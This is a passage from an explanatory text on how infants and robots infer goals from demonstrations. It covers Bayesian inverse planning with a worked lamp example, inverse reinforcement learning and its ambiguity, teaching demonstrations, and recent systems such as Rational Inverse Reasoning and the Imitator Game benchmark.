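Causal confusion resembles overimitation, since both the policy and the child give weight to something that doesn't matter. But the policy's error is about *when* to act. Braking is useful, but the policy brakes in response to something that didn't cause the driver to brake. A child who taps a box before opening it is repeating a step that does nothing. If Lyons and colleagues are right, the child is mistaken about what the tap does. If the child taps because that seems the proper way to open the box, the child may not be mistaken about causes.

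The consequences differ too. The child loses a few seconds and still gets the toy, while the car doesn't stop.

Behaviour cloning can also reproduce useless steps. A robot trained on recordings of Horner and Whiten's demonstrator would probably push the rod into the useless top hole, because she always did. It could do this without any belief about the box, sense of a rule or wish to please her. The same useless step could therefore have different causes in a robot and a child.

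The two errors also need different evidence to correct them. The child needs to see the box open without the tap, while the policy needs examples in which the light does not match the road conditions, such as a driver braking for a pedestrian when the bulb has failed. Xing's extra demonstrations provided this kind of evidence for the camera position.

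## Inferring a goal from an action, with a worked example

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can predict when a driver will brake without representing what she is trying to avoid. An observer can instead infer the goal that would make someone's action sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum named this process in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Ordinary planning produces actions from a goal and a situation, while inverse planning uses the actions and the situation to assign a probability to each goal the person might have had. Baker and colleagues meant it as a mathematical version of ideas such as Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action.

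### The lamp in numbers

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the observer's prior, and P(action | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this situation. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal and rescales the results, as in the calculation for the musical toy.

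To fill in P(action | goal), the observer needs some idea of how people choose what to do. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, take the cheapest way to their goal. For a choice between actions that would all achieve it, this gives

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is the effort an action takes. The exponential shrinks quickly as the cost grows, so people seldom choose actions that take a lot of effort. β measures how reliably they avoid effort. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, while someone with a very high β almost always chooses the action that takes the least effort.

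This kind of inference can reproduce a finding from some experiments, in which infants used their heads to light a lamp more often if the adult they had watched do so had her hands free. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the adult either just wants the light on or wants to turn it on with her head. The observer gives the second goal a prior of 0.3 and assumes that an adult with that goal always uses her head. Pressing the lamp with the head takes 3 units of effort. Pressing it with a hand takes 1 unit if the hand is free and 6 if it is holding a blanket closed. β is 1.

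If her hands are free and she just wants the light on, using her head has a weight of exp(−3) = 0.050 and using her hand has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368. The chance that she uses her head is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.368), or about 0.119. If her hands are occupied, the weight for using her hand falls to exp(−6) = 0.0025, and that chance rises to 0.953.

| | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| She just wants the light on | 0.7 × 0.119 = 0.083 | 0.7 × 0.953 = 0.667 |
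| She wants to use her head | 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 |
| Probability that using her head is part of the goal | 0.300 / 0.383 = 0.78 | 0.300 / 0.967 = 0.31 |

When the woman's hands are occupied, the probability that the head matters hardly changes from its starting point of 0.30, because almost anyone who wanted the light on would have used her head. When her hands are free, a woman who just wanted the light on would probably have used a hand, so the head press is good evidence that the head matters.

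If β is 0, the probability is 0.46 in both cases. The head press still raises the probability, because a woman who chooses at random uses her head only half the time, but the blanket makes no difference. If β is 2, the figures are 0.96 and 0.30. The contrast therefore depends on assuming that the demonstrator tends to avoid unnecessary effort.

These numbers illustrate the reasoning and do not fit the infant data. The 0.78 is one observer's degree of belief, and doesn't mean that 78% of infants should use their heads. If the adult pressed the lamp three times and the observer treated each press as a separate choice, the figure for free hands would rise above 0.99, but infants were much less consistent than that.

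The example also includes only two goals, and an observer that had never considered using the head as a goal could not infer it. *Modeling the development of infant imitation using inverse reinforcement learning* suggests that the features infants use to represent events change as they develop. If so, infants of different ages might consider different goals when watching the same demonstration.

An observer doesn't have to assume the same β for everyone. Infants are usually surprised by roundabout routes, but *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), which presents tests for comparing machines with infants, describes an exception. Infants who had seen a shape take needless detours from the start had no expectation about its next route. In terms of the formula, they may have inferred that its β was low.

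### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on adults. In their first experiment, 16 people watched films of a dot crossing a grid towards one of three letters. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. A wall ran up from the bottom edge of the grid, sometimes with a gap in it. Each film paused partway, and people rated how likely each letter was to be the goal.

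An alien that goes round the top of a solid wall could be heading for A, in the top right corner, or B, in the bottom right. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B should go through the gap. People reasoned this way, rating B a less likely goal when an alien went round a wall with a gap than when it made the same movements round a solid wall. Like the free hands in the lamp experiment, the gap was an easier option that the alien didn't use.

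The researchers compared people's ratings with several models. An inverse planning model in which the alien could change its mind had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings. A crude rule that used only the alien's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, because the two models usually gave the same answer. The two models differed when an alien had gone round a wall with a gap and its latest move suited A and B equally. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The crude rule could not account for this because it left out the earlier part of the route.

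Another of their experiments is a closer parallel to the head press, because it tested whether people would treat an odd route as part of the goal. The 23 participants saw an alien travel to its destination up to four times. After each journey, they judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go straight to its destination or pass through a particular spot on the way. People inferred that the alien wanted to visit the spot if it had made a detour across open floor, but not if a wall explained its turns. They became more confident when the detour was longer or repeated.

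A model that allowed for such stops had a correlation of 0.96 with these judgements, while one that allowed for only a final destination had a correlation of about zero. But the model with stops was not the best in the first experiment, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5 across the paper's three experiments. The fit was good over a range of values, and the researchers corrected for the extra flexibility of the more complex models. Even so, anyone predicting judgements in a new task would first have to decide which kinds of goal people will consider and how sensible they will expect the alien to be. The experiments also can't show whether people would have assumed the dots were sensible if nobody had called them intelligent.

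### From destinations to rewards

A destination is a simple goal. A taxi driver wants to reach an address, but may also want to save fuel and avoid a busy junction. Inverse reinforcement learning can capture such preferences, because a reward can depend on several things. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make a given policy the best possible, and gave three algorithms for finding a reward from behaviour.

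Real drivers don't always take the best route, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated their choices as noisy. Their method makes better routes exponentially more likely:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

This is the lamp formula with the reward in place of −β × cost. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same team trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model could predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination from the first part of a journey.

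A reward can be useful where a copied policy would fail. If a robot with one arm learns from a person who opens jars with two, it can make little use of the person's movements, but it can still pursue the goal of getting the lid off. It can also look for a better method than the person's, whereas a policy trained only to predict the person's actions isn't trained to improve on them.

Inferring what others want can also help a learner choose whom to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had 150 adults collect coloured gems in an online maze. Participants first saw two simulated agents choose gems. One agent valued the colours as they did. The researchers then hid the gems' locations, so participants could see only which way each agent went. Of the 72 people who did this part, 63 followed the agent that shared their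 preferences.

When the gems were new and nobody had told participants what they were worth, about 70% to 75% still followed that agent. They copied a path, but they chose which path to copy by inferring a goal. The evidence is less clear for agents that people had only seen making the same choices as an agent they trusted. In the first such round, 52 of 78 people followed the right agent, but in the second only 41 did, which is close to chance. Some may have wanted to find out what the other gem was worth.

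### Purposes that behaviour cannot tell apart

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward that is the same for every outcome, for example, is consistent with anything a person does. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Some of it goes away when the observer sees the person in other situations. A woman who presses a lamp with her head while holding a blanket may or may not care about using her head, but seeing how she presses it when her hands are free would help to settle the question.

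*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that arises when an observer knows neither what a person wants nor how rational she is. Further observation can't remove it. In the lamp formula, for example, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the cost, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A woman who dislikes effort and sensibly avoids it therefore behaves exactly like one who enjoys effort but perversely avoids it.

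An observer who gets only one of the signs wrong can draw the opposite conclusion from the same head press. For example, with the original costs and a β of −1, the probability that using her head is part of the goal is 0.33 if her hands are free and 0.90 if they are occupied.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's general version, a *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Even an observer who already knows what she would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward, because for any reward, some planner would turn it into her actual behaviour. Whatever policy a machine follows on her behalf, it falls short of the best policy under some possible reward by at least half as much as the worst policy could.

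Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
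- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because it has to generate the behaviour. A program that reverses both her true planner and her true reward is also only slightly longer than one that leaves them as they are, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

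These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. They also argue, but do not prove, that the right explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

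They give a more realistic example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he has the cards. Staying in is sensible in both cases, even though she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

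A machine may not need to know the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward, even if it never identifies that reward. This works well if the expert is skilled and the machine will do the same task in similar conditions. It is less helpful if the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes, since matching her performance may mean repeating them. In a new situation, two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well may also lead to different actions.

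Armstrong and Mindermann respond that observers need assumptions that they can't derive from behaviour alone. People judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. One could be that others avoid needless effort. It can still be reasonable, then, to infer that the head matters when the woman's hands are free, but the inference rests on an assumption about her that no number of head presses could establish. Robot systems that infer purposes, such as the more recent Rational Inverse Reasoning, also need such an assumption.

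Researchers can make the assumption more realistic by building in known biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan instead tried to have a network learn the demonstrator's planner from data. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method would have, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the planner.

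Knowing how a person reaches her decisions can also help. If Alice's thoughts were a computer program, an observer could check whether she had worked out the odds or studied Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest this themselves, but point out that the observer would have to know what each part of the program stood for, which is much harder with a brain. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that she is honest and knows how she made her decision.

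### Demonstrators who are teaching

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is only trying to do the task. But a person who knows that someone is learning from her may act differently. In an example from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a cook teaching a beginner to cook a chicken might make a point of washing her hands where the beginner can see, to show that raw meat must not touch other food.

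Their model uses the same idea of a helpful teacher as the model of the musical toy, but here the learner has to infer a reward:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

The right-hand side is the probability that an observer would infer the correct reward from the demonstration. The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration.

Ho and colleagues tested the model by having 59 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned money for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route clearly distinguished the goal from the others. People showing a partner took that route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. Those showing a partner took it more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

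In a second experiment, the grid had coloured tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away points. People who were just doing the task went straight to the goal. Those who were showing a partner wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task.

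The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task. It learned the value of the colours better from the people who were showing. This suggests that a machine can benefit from teaching without recognising it. But the researchers had prevented the program from concluding that a coloured tile was worth points. Without this restriction, if someone had circled on orange tiles to show that they were safe, the program might have concluded that the person liked orange.

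A learner that recognises teaching can avoid that mistake. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry special meaning only if the demonstrator and the observer both understand that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. These cues can then help the observer tell essential steps from incidental ones.

In the lamp example, a teacher who just wanted the light on would have a reason to avoid using her head, because doing so would wrongly suggest that the head matters. If the observer knows that she is teaching, Ho and colleagues' formula with an α of 2 raises the probability that the head matters from 0.78 to 0.90 when her hands are free, and from 0.31 to 0.57 when they are occupied. The second increase is hard to believe, and infants whom the adult addressed seldom used their heads if she was holding a blanket. The formula fails here because it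 ignores the teacher's effort, so it implies that a good teacher would let go of the blanket however cold she was.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) extends the idea by treating learning from a person as a two-player game. The person and the robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to find out what she wants. Her best move is sometimes to do the task less efficiently than she could, because the robot may learn more from that demonstration.

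### Robots that compare costs

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, built robots that copy selectively without calculating the probability of any goal. One robot watches another travel to a target, then plans its own route from the same start to the same end, allowing for any obstacles the demonstrator faced. It then compares the costs:

ΔE = |estimated cost of the observed route − estimated cost of the planned route| × S

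S weights each part of the demonstration by how noticeable it is, and the researchers set it to 1 in their tests. If ΔE is below a threshold, the robot copies only the destination. Otherwise it adds the midpoint of the observed route as a subgoal, plans again and recalculates ΔE. It keeps adding intermediate points until ΔE is below the threshold.

The numbers from the lamp example also illustrate this rule. If the adult's hands are free, the easiest plan is to press the lamp with a hand, which takes 1 unit of effort. Using her head takes 3, so the difference is 2. If her hands are occupied, using her head is the easiest plan, so the difference is 0. With a threshold of 1, the observer copies the head press only when her hands are free. The rule needs no prior, but someone has to choose the threshold.

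The researchers tested this with two small humanoid NAO robots, a demonstrator and an imitator, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. They treated shorter routes as more efficient. When the demonstrator made a detour across open floor, the imitator went to the target by way of the detour's midpoint. When obstacles made the detour necessary, the imitator went straight to the target. It also went straight there when obstacles were present but the demonstrator had been programmed to make the detour with or without them. The imitator therefore responded to whether the obstacles could explain the detour, not to whether they had actually caused it.

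The rule doesn't depend on whether the observed route is better or worse than the planned one, so a robot can also learn a better method. In a second experiment, the imitator's planner left out part of the arena, so the imitator took a long way round. After watching the other robot go straight through, the imitator added points from that route until it could follow the shorter path.

Vanderelst and Winfield also suggest that the rule explains what infants do. An infant can only guess how much effort an unfamiliar action takes. If an adult does something that looks wasteful, the infant's guess may be wrong, and the infant can find out by trying the action. This would explain why infants who copy the head press usually use a hand as well, since they can then compare the two. For the blanket to matter, though, an infant would have to think of the head press as a solution for someone whose hands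 are full. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this is possible because a few infants use their heads without having seen anyone do it.

The explanation makes some risky predictions. Changing the order of the steps in a demonstration should not affect how much children copy, and they should copy surprisingly easy methods as much as surprisingly hard ones. The rule can't explain why an observer would copy one of two methods that take equal effort, such as going left round an obstacle instead of right. It also has trouble explaining overimitation. A child who copies a useless step to find out how much effort it takes should know after the first try, but the children in Horner and Whiten's study kept copying it.

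## A robot that asks which purpose makes a demonstration sensible

In the lamp example, the observer knew the only two possible goals in advance. A robot watching someone clear a table has no list of possible goals. The person might be sorting things by colour, putting the cutlery away first, or just making room for a plate.

One solution is to program in the possible intentions. *NeuroCERIL* (Davis, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives a neural network a set of cause-and-effect rules. One rule is that someone who intends to relocate an object will grasp it, move it and let go. Another is that someone who intends to swap two objects will carry out several relocations. The network works backwards from actions to intentions, but it can find only the intentions that its rules cover.

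*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to generate possible purposes for a demonstration. A planner then works out how sensible the demonstration would have been for each purpose. The first version, posted in August 2025, had tests only in simulation, and a later version added tests on a real robot arm.

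### From a recording to a program

The system learns a task from one or three demonstrations. On the real robot, a person wearing a virtual reality headset steers the arm for two to four minutes while cameras film the table. The system then goes through five steps:

1. It reconstructs the scene. A vision-language model labels the objects, and other networks outline them and estimate their shapes and positions. This produces a record of facts at each moment, such as that a spoon is in a cup. To keep track of objects, the system assumes that whatever the gripper holds moves with it and everything else stays still.
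2. A vision-language model receives the demonstration and some example programs, and writes five possible purposes as short programs.
3. The planner scores each program by how well it explains the demonstration.
4. The model receives the scores, with notes on what went wrong, and writes improved programs. The system then scores these, and so on. Three rounds worked well in the simulated tests.
5. The robot applies the program with the highest score to a new scene and plans its own movements.

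A program can refer to kinds of object rather than particular ones. "Put the green objects on the left and the blue objects on the right" gives three goals in a scene with two green blocks and a blue one, and ten goals in a scene with ten green and blue blocks. A program can also include an order, a condition ("if there is a triangle") or a constraint on how the robot acts. The planner turns the goals into steps such as picking up and placing, then searches for physically possible grasps and movements to carry them out.

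In one of the real tasks, the demonstrator put fruit in a bowl and then utensils in a cup. One of the model's first programs reversed the order. The planner scored it zero and reported which stage had finished too early. Another program had the right order and scored 0.08. The model then added a requirement that the utensils stand upright, on the grounds that people normally put long tools in a cup that way, and the score rose to 0.12.

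### Three parts of a score

The score estimates how probable the demonstration would be if the demonstrator had a given purpose. As in the lamp example, Bayes' rule combines this estimate with a prior. Here the prior comes from the vision-language model, which is instructed to prefer short, general programs.

The score depends first on whether the demonstration achieved the purpose. If it didn't, the purpose gets a probability of zero, as the program with the wrong order did.

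Next, the planner looks for other ways the demonstrator could have achieved the same purpose, and compares their costs:

P(plan | purpose) = exp(−β × cost of this plan) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all the plans considered

This is the formula from the lamp example, with whole plans as the options instead of the head and the hand. The cost depends mainly on how far the robot moves. In the simulated tests, β was 0.5 and each grasp added to the cost.

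Zandonati and colleagues explain this part with a detour. To put invented numbers on such a case, suppose the demonstrator carries a mug to a coaster but sets it down somewhere else on the way. The direct plan has a cost of 2, and the plan with the stop has a cost of 8. If the only purpose is to get the mug onto the coaster, the formula gives the longer plan a probability of about 5%. If the stop is part of the purpose, the shorter plan fails, so the longer one has a probability of 100%. Seeing the stop therefore multiplies the odds of the second purpose over the first by about 21.

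If the demonstrator had no shorter way to reach the coaster, the detour would fit both purposes equally well. In one simulated task, for example, the demonstrator moves a green circle and then moves the object whose colour doesn't match the others to the top right corner. The circle is in the way, so moving it isn't evidence of where the demonstrator wants it to be.

Some purposes make almost no difference to the effort a movement takes. Carrying a mug upright takes about as much effort as carrying it tilted, so comparing effort can't show whether the demonstrator meant to keep it upright. The third part of the score therefore measures how specific a purpose is. The planner generates many ways of putting the mug on the coaster without any rule about its orientation, and the system checks how many of them keep it upright.

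Suppose one in 20 of the possible plans keeps the mug upright. An upright mug is then 20 times as probable if keeping it upright was part of the purpose than if it wasn't. After three demonstrations with the mug upright each time, the factor is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. If nearly all the plans kept the mug upright anyway, the robot would learn little about the purpose even from three demonstrations.

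This third part also favours purposes that are too specific. After one demonstration, the purpose "put the mug on the coaster with its handle pointing at the window" could score very well, because few plans would achieve it by chance. The preference for short programs counts against it, and a second demonstration with the handle pointing elsewhere rules it out.

### Thirty-five puzzles on a flat table

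Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 simulated tasks, in which a dot slides coloured shapes around a two-dimensional table. Twenty-five are mainly spatial, such as moving the smallest object to the centre. The other ten add conditions, counting or a fixed order. In one, the circles go in the top right if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes go there if it doesn't.

One demonstration often fits many purposes. In an example given to human participants, a blue box moves out of the top right corner and a red circle takes its place. The purpose could have been to move the red circle, all the circles, everything red, or everything except blue boxes.

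The researchers tested each program the system had inferred with three new sets of objects, each in five random layouts. The table shows how often the resulting behaviour achieved the real purpose. For comparison, the same vision-language model revised its own programs without the planner's score.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
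| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| With conditions, counting or order | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled success on the spatial tasks when the robot used the score, but made little difference without it. This makes sense, because a purpose that fits one demonstration by chance has to make all three look sensible to keep a high score. The result for the harder tasks is less certain, because the difference of about ten points is not large compared with the margins of error.

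The first and current versions of the paper also differ on how much help the comparison model had. The current version describes a model that could revise its programs and had the full reconstruction of the scene. The first version gives the same 22.4% but describes it as the result of the model's initial suggestions, without any revision. If the first version is right, some of the improvement could come from the extra rounds of revision rather than from the score.

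The researchers also showed the videos to 24 people and asked them to describe each task. They excluded one person who had misunderstood the survey. After three demonstrations, the system identified the purpose more often than people did after one, but less often than people did after three. It matched people when the researchers counted it as right if any of its five best programs was correct. That comparison favors the system, since each person gave only one answer.

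The system succeeded more often than it identified the purpose. If the real purpose is to put an object in either of the top corners, a program that always chooses the top right corner passes the test without being correct. Success rates therefore overstate the system's understanding. Because the purposes are short programs, a person can read them and spot such mistakes, which would be much harder with a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

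### Four tasks with a real arm

The real robot had four tasks:

- put coloured blocks in bowls of the same colour, and the other blocks in a different container
- put fruit in a bowl, then utensils upright in a cup
- put utensils upright in a cup, then cans in a cardboard box
- stack blocks in the order of the rainbow

Each task had three trials with different demonstrations, and the researchers tested the resulting programs in new scenes with unfamiliar objects and clutter. The system recovered the purpose in three of the four tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. Success in new scenes rose from 42% after one demonstration to 57% after three. More demonstrations could still help once the system had recovered the purpose, for example by showing more precisely which objects to move. Without the score, the system never recovered the purpose, and the researchers consider its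 few successes coincidental.

Zandonati and colleagues report two different figures for how much the score improves success. In the text, removing the score cuts success after three demonstrations from 57% to 10%, a fall of 47 points. In the abstract, the gain is 34 points after one demonstration and 28 after three. The abstract probably compares the full system with the best of several reduced versions, which would have succeeded about 8% of the time after one demonstration and 29% after three. This fits a surprising result in the text, where a model without the score did better without the scene reconstruction too. The researchers think the reconstruction had led the model to write programs that fitted the demonstration too closely.

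On that reading, the 47 points are what the score adds when everything else stays the same, and the 28 points are the advantage over the best alternative the researchers tried. Both are large, but there were only four tasks, so one more failure would have cut the share of purposes recovered from 75% to 50%.

The 57% refers to plans that achieve the purpose in a reconstruction of the new scene, not to how often the arm finished the job. When the arm carried out such plans, it sometimes missed or dropped an object, and it couldn't recover because it follows the whole plan without checking what has happened.

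The researchers also made parts of the inference easier. Two of the four tasks require upright utensils, and the model's instructions included a ready-made function for keeping a chosen part of an object pointing up. The model had to recognise that the function was relevant, but it didn't have to come up with the idea. The demonstrator steered the robot's own arm, so the system didn't have to work out how a person's hand movements correspond to a gripper's.

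### Purposes it cannot find

The system can't infer a purpose that no demonstration achieved. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the system assigns zero probability to the coaster being the goal, however long they held the mug there. It would therefore fail Meltzoff's test, in which 18-month-olds pulled apart a dumbbell after seeing an adult try and fail to do so. The system can handle a mistake that the demonstrator corrects, such as putting the mug in the wrong place first. Zandonati and colleagues accept this limitation because checking whether a demonstration reached a goal is much faster than calculating how close it came.

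The system also cannot detect actions that change none of the facts it records, such as whether an object is on a surface or in a container. It would therefore leave out a tap on a lid without testing whether the tap mattered. But it can detect a useless step that moves an object. Because that step takes effort and the planner can find an easier plan that skips it, purposes that include the step should score higher. A child who copies a useless step may be reasoning in a similar way.

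The planner also limits which purposes the robot can consider. The real robot can only pick up, place and drop objects, so it can't evaluate whether someone is wiping a table or pouring a drink. Adding a skill means specifying a model of when the robot can use it and what it changes. Zandonati and colleagues would like future systems to build these models when they need them.

At the end, the system keeps only the most probable purpose. If sorting by colour has a probability of 45% and sorting by size has 40%, it sorts by colour just as it would if that purpose were certain. The researchers suggest using these probabilities to make teaching interactive. A robot could then ask for a demonstration with a large red block and a small red block, which would show whether the teacher is sorting by colour or by size.

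The system assumes that demonstrators tend to avoid effort and, through the vision-language model, that their purpose is a common one. The second assumption is useful for tidying a kitchen, but it could mislead the robot if someone has an unusual purpose.

### Other robots that learn from a few demonstrations

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also compares a demonstration with what the person could have done instead, but uses a language model to interpret the difference. The model receives measurements from the demonstration and from a reference route, such as the shortest path, and describes the purpose that would explain why they differ. For example, if a person carries coffee the long way round a laptop, the purpose might be to keep liquids away from electronics.

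The system then uses this description to decide which new objects to treat as equivalent to the old ones. Suppose a robot has learned a reward from watching someone pack a paintbrush. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, modelling clay is a better match than a toothbrush, which has a similar name, or a broomstick, which looks similar. The system therefore treats the clay like the paintbrush and applies the reward it learned.

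In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this approach outperformed methods that matched objects by appearance or name at predicting which of two routes a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two more complex tasks and by 7% on the other two. It also outperformed the same language model without a description of the purpose, so the benefit did not come only from the model's general knowledge of objects. But the "human" preferences in these tests came from a reward the researchers programmed, and real people may not follow such a reward as closely. A smaller test with a real robot arm, on two of the tasks, gave similar results.

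Amin and colleagues' system can also describe a purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and it doesn't detect when its description is uncertain. If it described the purpose as "pack painting supplies", for example, it would leave out the clay. The planner in Rational Inverse Reasoning calculates whether the demonstration would make sense under each description, a check that this system lacks.

Language models can also help when a person gives an instruction along with the demonstration. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses the instruction and the demonstration to mark which parts of the scene matter, and training then discourages the reward from depending on the rest. This deals with misleading cues like the brake light on the dashboard, but relies on the model to recognise what is irrelevant.

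A robot may not need to state a purpose. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SeeTraceAct*, trained a policy that takes a single video of an unfamiliar task as part of its input and acts on it directly. In their real-world tests, a robot arm learned from a human demonstrator, a difference in bodies that Zandonati and colleagues avoided. Average success was 9.5 percentage points higher than with the other methods they tried. Without a written purpose, however, a person can't check the robot's interpretation of the video before it moves.

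## The Imitator Game: robots tested on motions, results and purposes

A robot that learns from videos of people will rarely find the same objects in the same places. If it copies the person's movements, it will fail as soon as someone moves the cup, but if it has worked out what the person wanted, it might manage even without a cup. To test how well robots handle such changes, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, showed them a video of a person doing a task and then had them do it in a changed scene, without telling them how much it had changed.

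In the researchers' main example, the person makes tea by steeping a tea bag.

| The robot's scene | With the tea | The most the robot can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects in the same places | The tea bag is where it was in the video | The movement |
| Same objects, moved | The tea bag is in front of the robot instead of on the right | The final state of each object |
| Different objects of the same kind | There are loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task of making tea |
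| Objects of a different kind | There is only matcha powder, which the robot has to mix in | The purpose of making a drink |

In the psychologists' terms, the robot can imitate if the scene is unchanged, but can only emulate if the objects have moved. Making tea from loose leaves is also emulation, but the result is described more loosely. Making matcha comes closest to copying a goal, because the robot has to treat the drink as the goal and steeping as optional.

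The match with actions, results and goals is only approximate, however. Meltzoff's toddlers had to infer a goal that the adult never reached, whereas these videos show people succeeding. A robot could make the matcha by copying a result, if it represented that result broadly enough. And if the scene is unchanged, we can't tell from a robot's success whether it copied the movement or only the result.

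### The robots and their judges

The team recorded 11,700 pairs of episodes in which a person and a remotely controlled two-armed robot did the same task. They made another 10,000 pairs by matching human videos with simulated robots. The more than 50 tasks come from homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. Most tasks have all four kinds of scene, but the researchers left out substitute objects where these would be dangerous or make no sense.

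The researchers then trained nine existing models, all of which use a form of behaviour cloning with information about the human video as an extra input. Four of them, including π0.5, take instructions in words, so they received a written description of the video. XSkill and UniSkill learn a shared representation of what people and robots do. ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT received a numerical summary of the video from a separate network. The researchers tried three such networks with each of these three models, bringing the total across all nine models to 15 versions.

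The tests used five tasks from the training data and five new ones. The models attempted the new tasks either straight away or after further training (fine-tuning) on ten demonstrations of each task. All 15 versions controlled simulated robots, and a program checked whether the objects ended up in the right state. Four models also controlled a real robot, and people judged the results.

Ten volunteers with no other role in the project judged the robots' attempts. For each comparison, a volunteer watched the human video next to two robot attempts at the same task in the same scene, without knowing which models had produced them. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, rated its quality as an imitation from 0 to 10, and chose the better attempt. The volunteers made 5,000 comparisons of real robots and 15,000 of simulated ones. Their verdicts on the simulated robots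 correlated well with the automatic checks (0.86), but the researchers do not report how often two volunteers agreed.

### Where success falls

The table shows average success rates. The rows for the real robot cover four models, and the row for simulation covers all 15 versions.

| | Same scene | Objects moved | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, training tasks | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
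| Real robot, new tasks after fine-tuning | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Real robot, new tasks without fine-tuning | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Simulation, new tasks after fine-tuning | 58% | 55% | 37% | 54% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the decisive barrier is having to use a different kind of object for the same purpose. They rely mainly on the real robot's results after fine-tuning, where success barely changes until the last kind of scene. The volunteers' ratings follow the same pattern, at about 6.2 out of 10 for the first three kinds of scene and 5.6 for the last.

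XSkill, the best of the four models on these tasks, accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. It succeeded in 56% of attempts with a different object of the same kind, but only 29% with a different kind of object. ACT did equally well with both (33%). On the training tasks, however, XSkill's success rate fell only from 63% to 57%, and the other models' rates fell further, so the drop on the real robot is not specific to one model.

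But the drop does not appear without fine-tuning. Success was low in every kind of scene, and slightly higher with substitute objects than in an unchanged scene. The differences may mean little at such low rates. Still, a robot that has never practised a task should most need to work out the task's purpose from the video.

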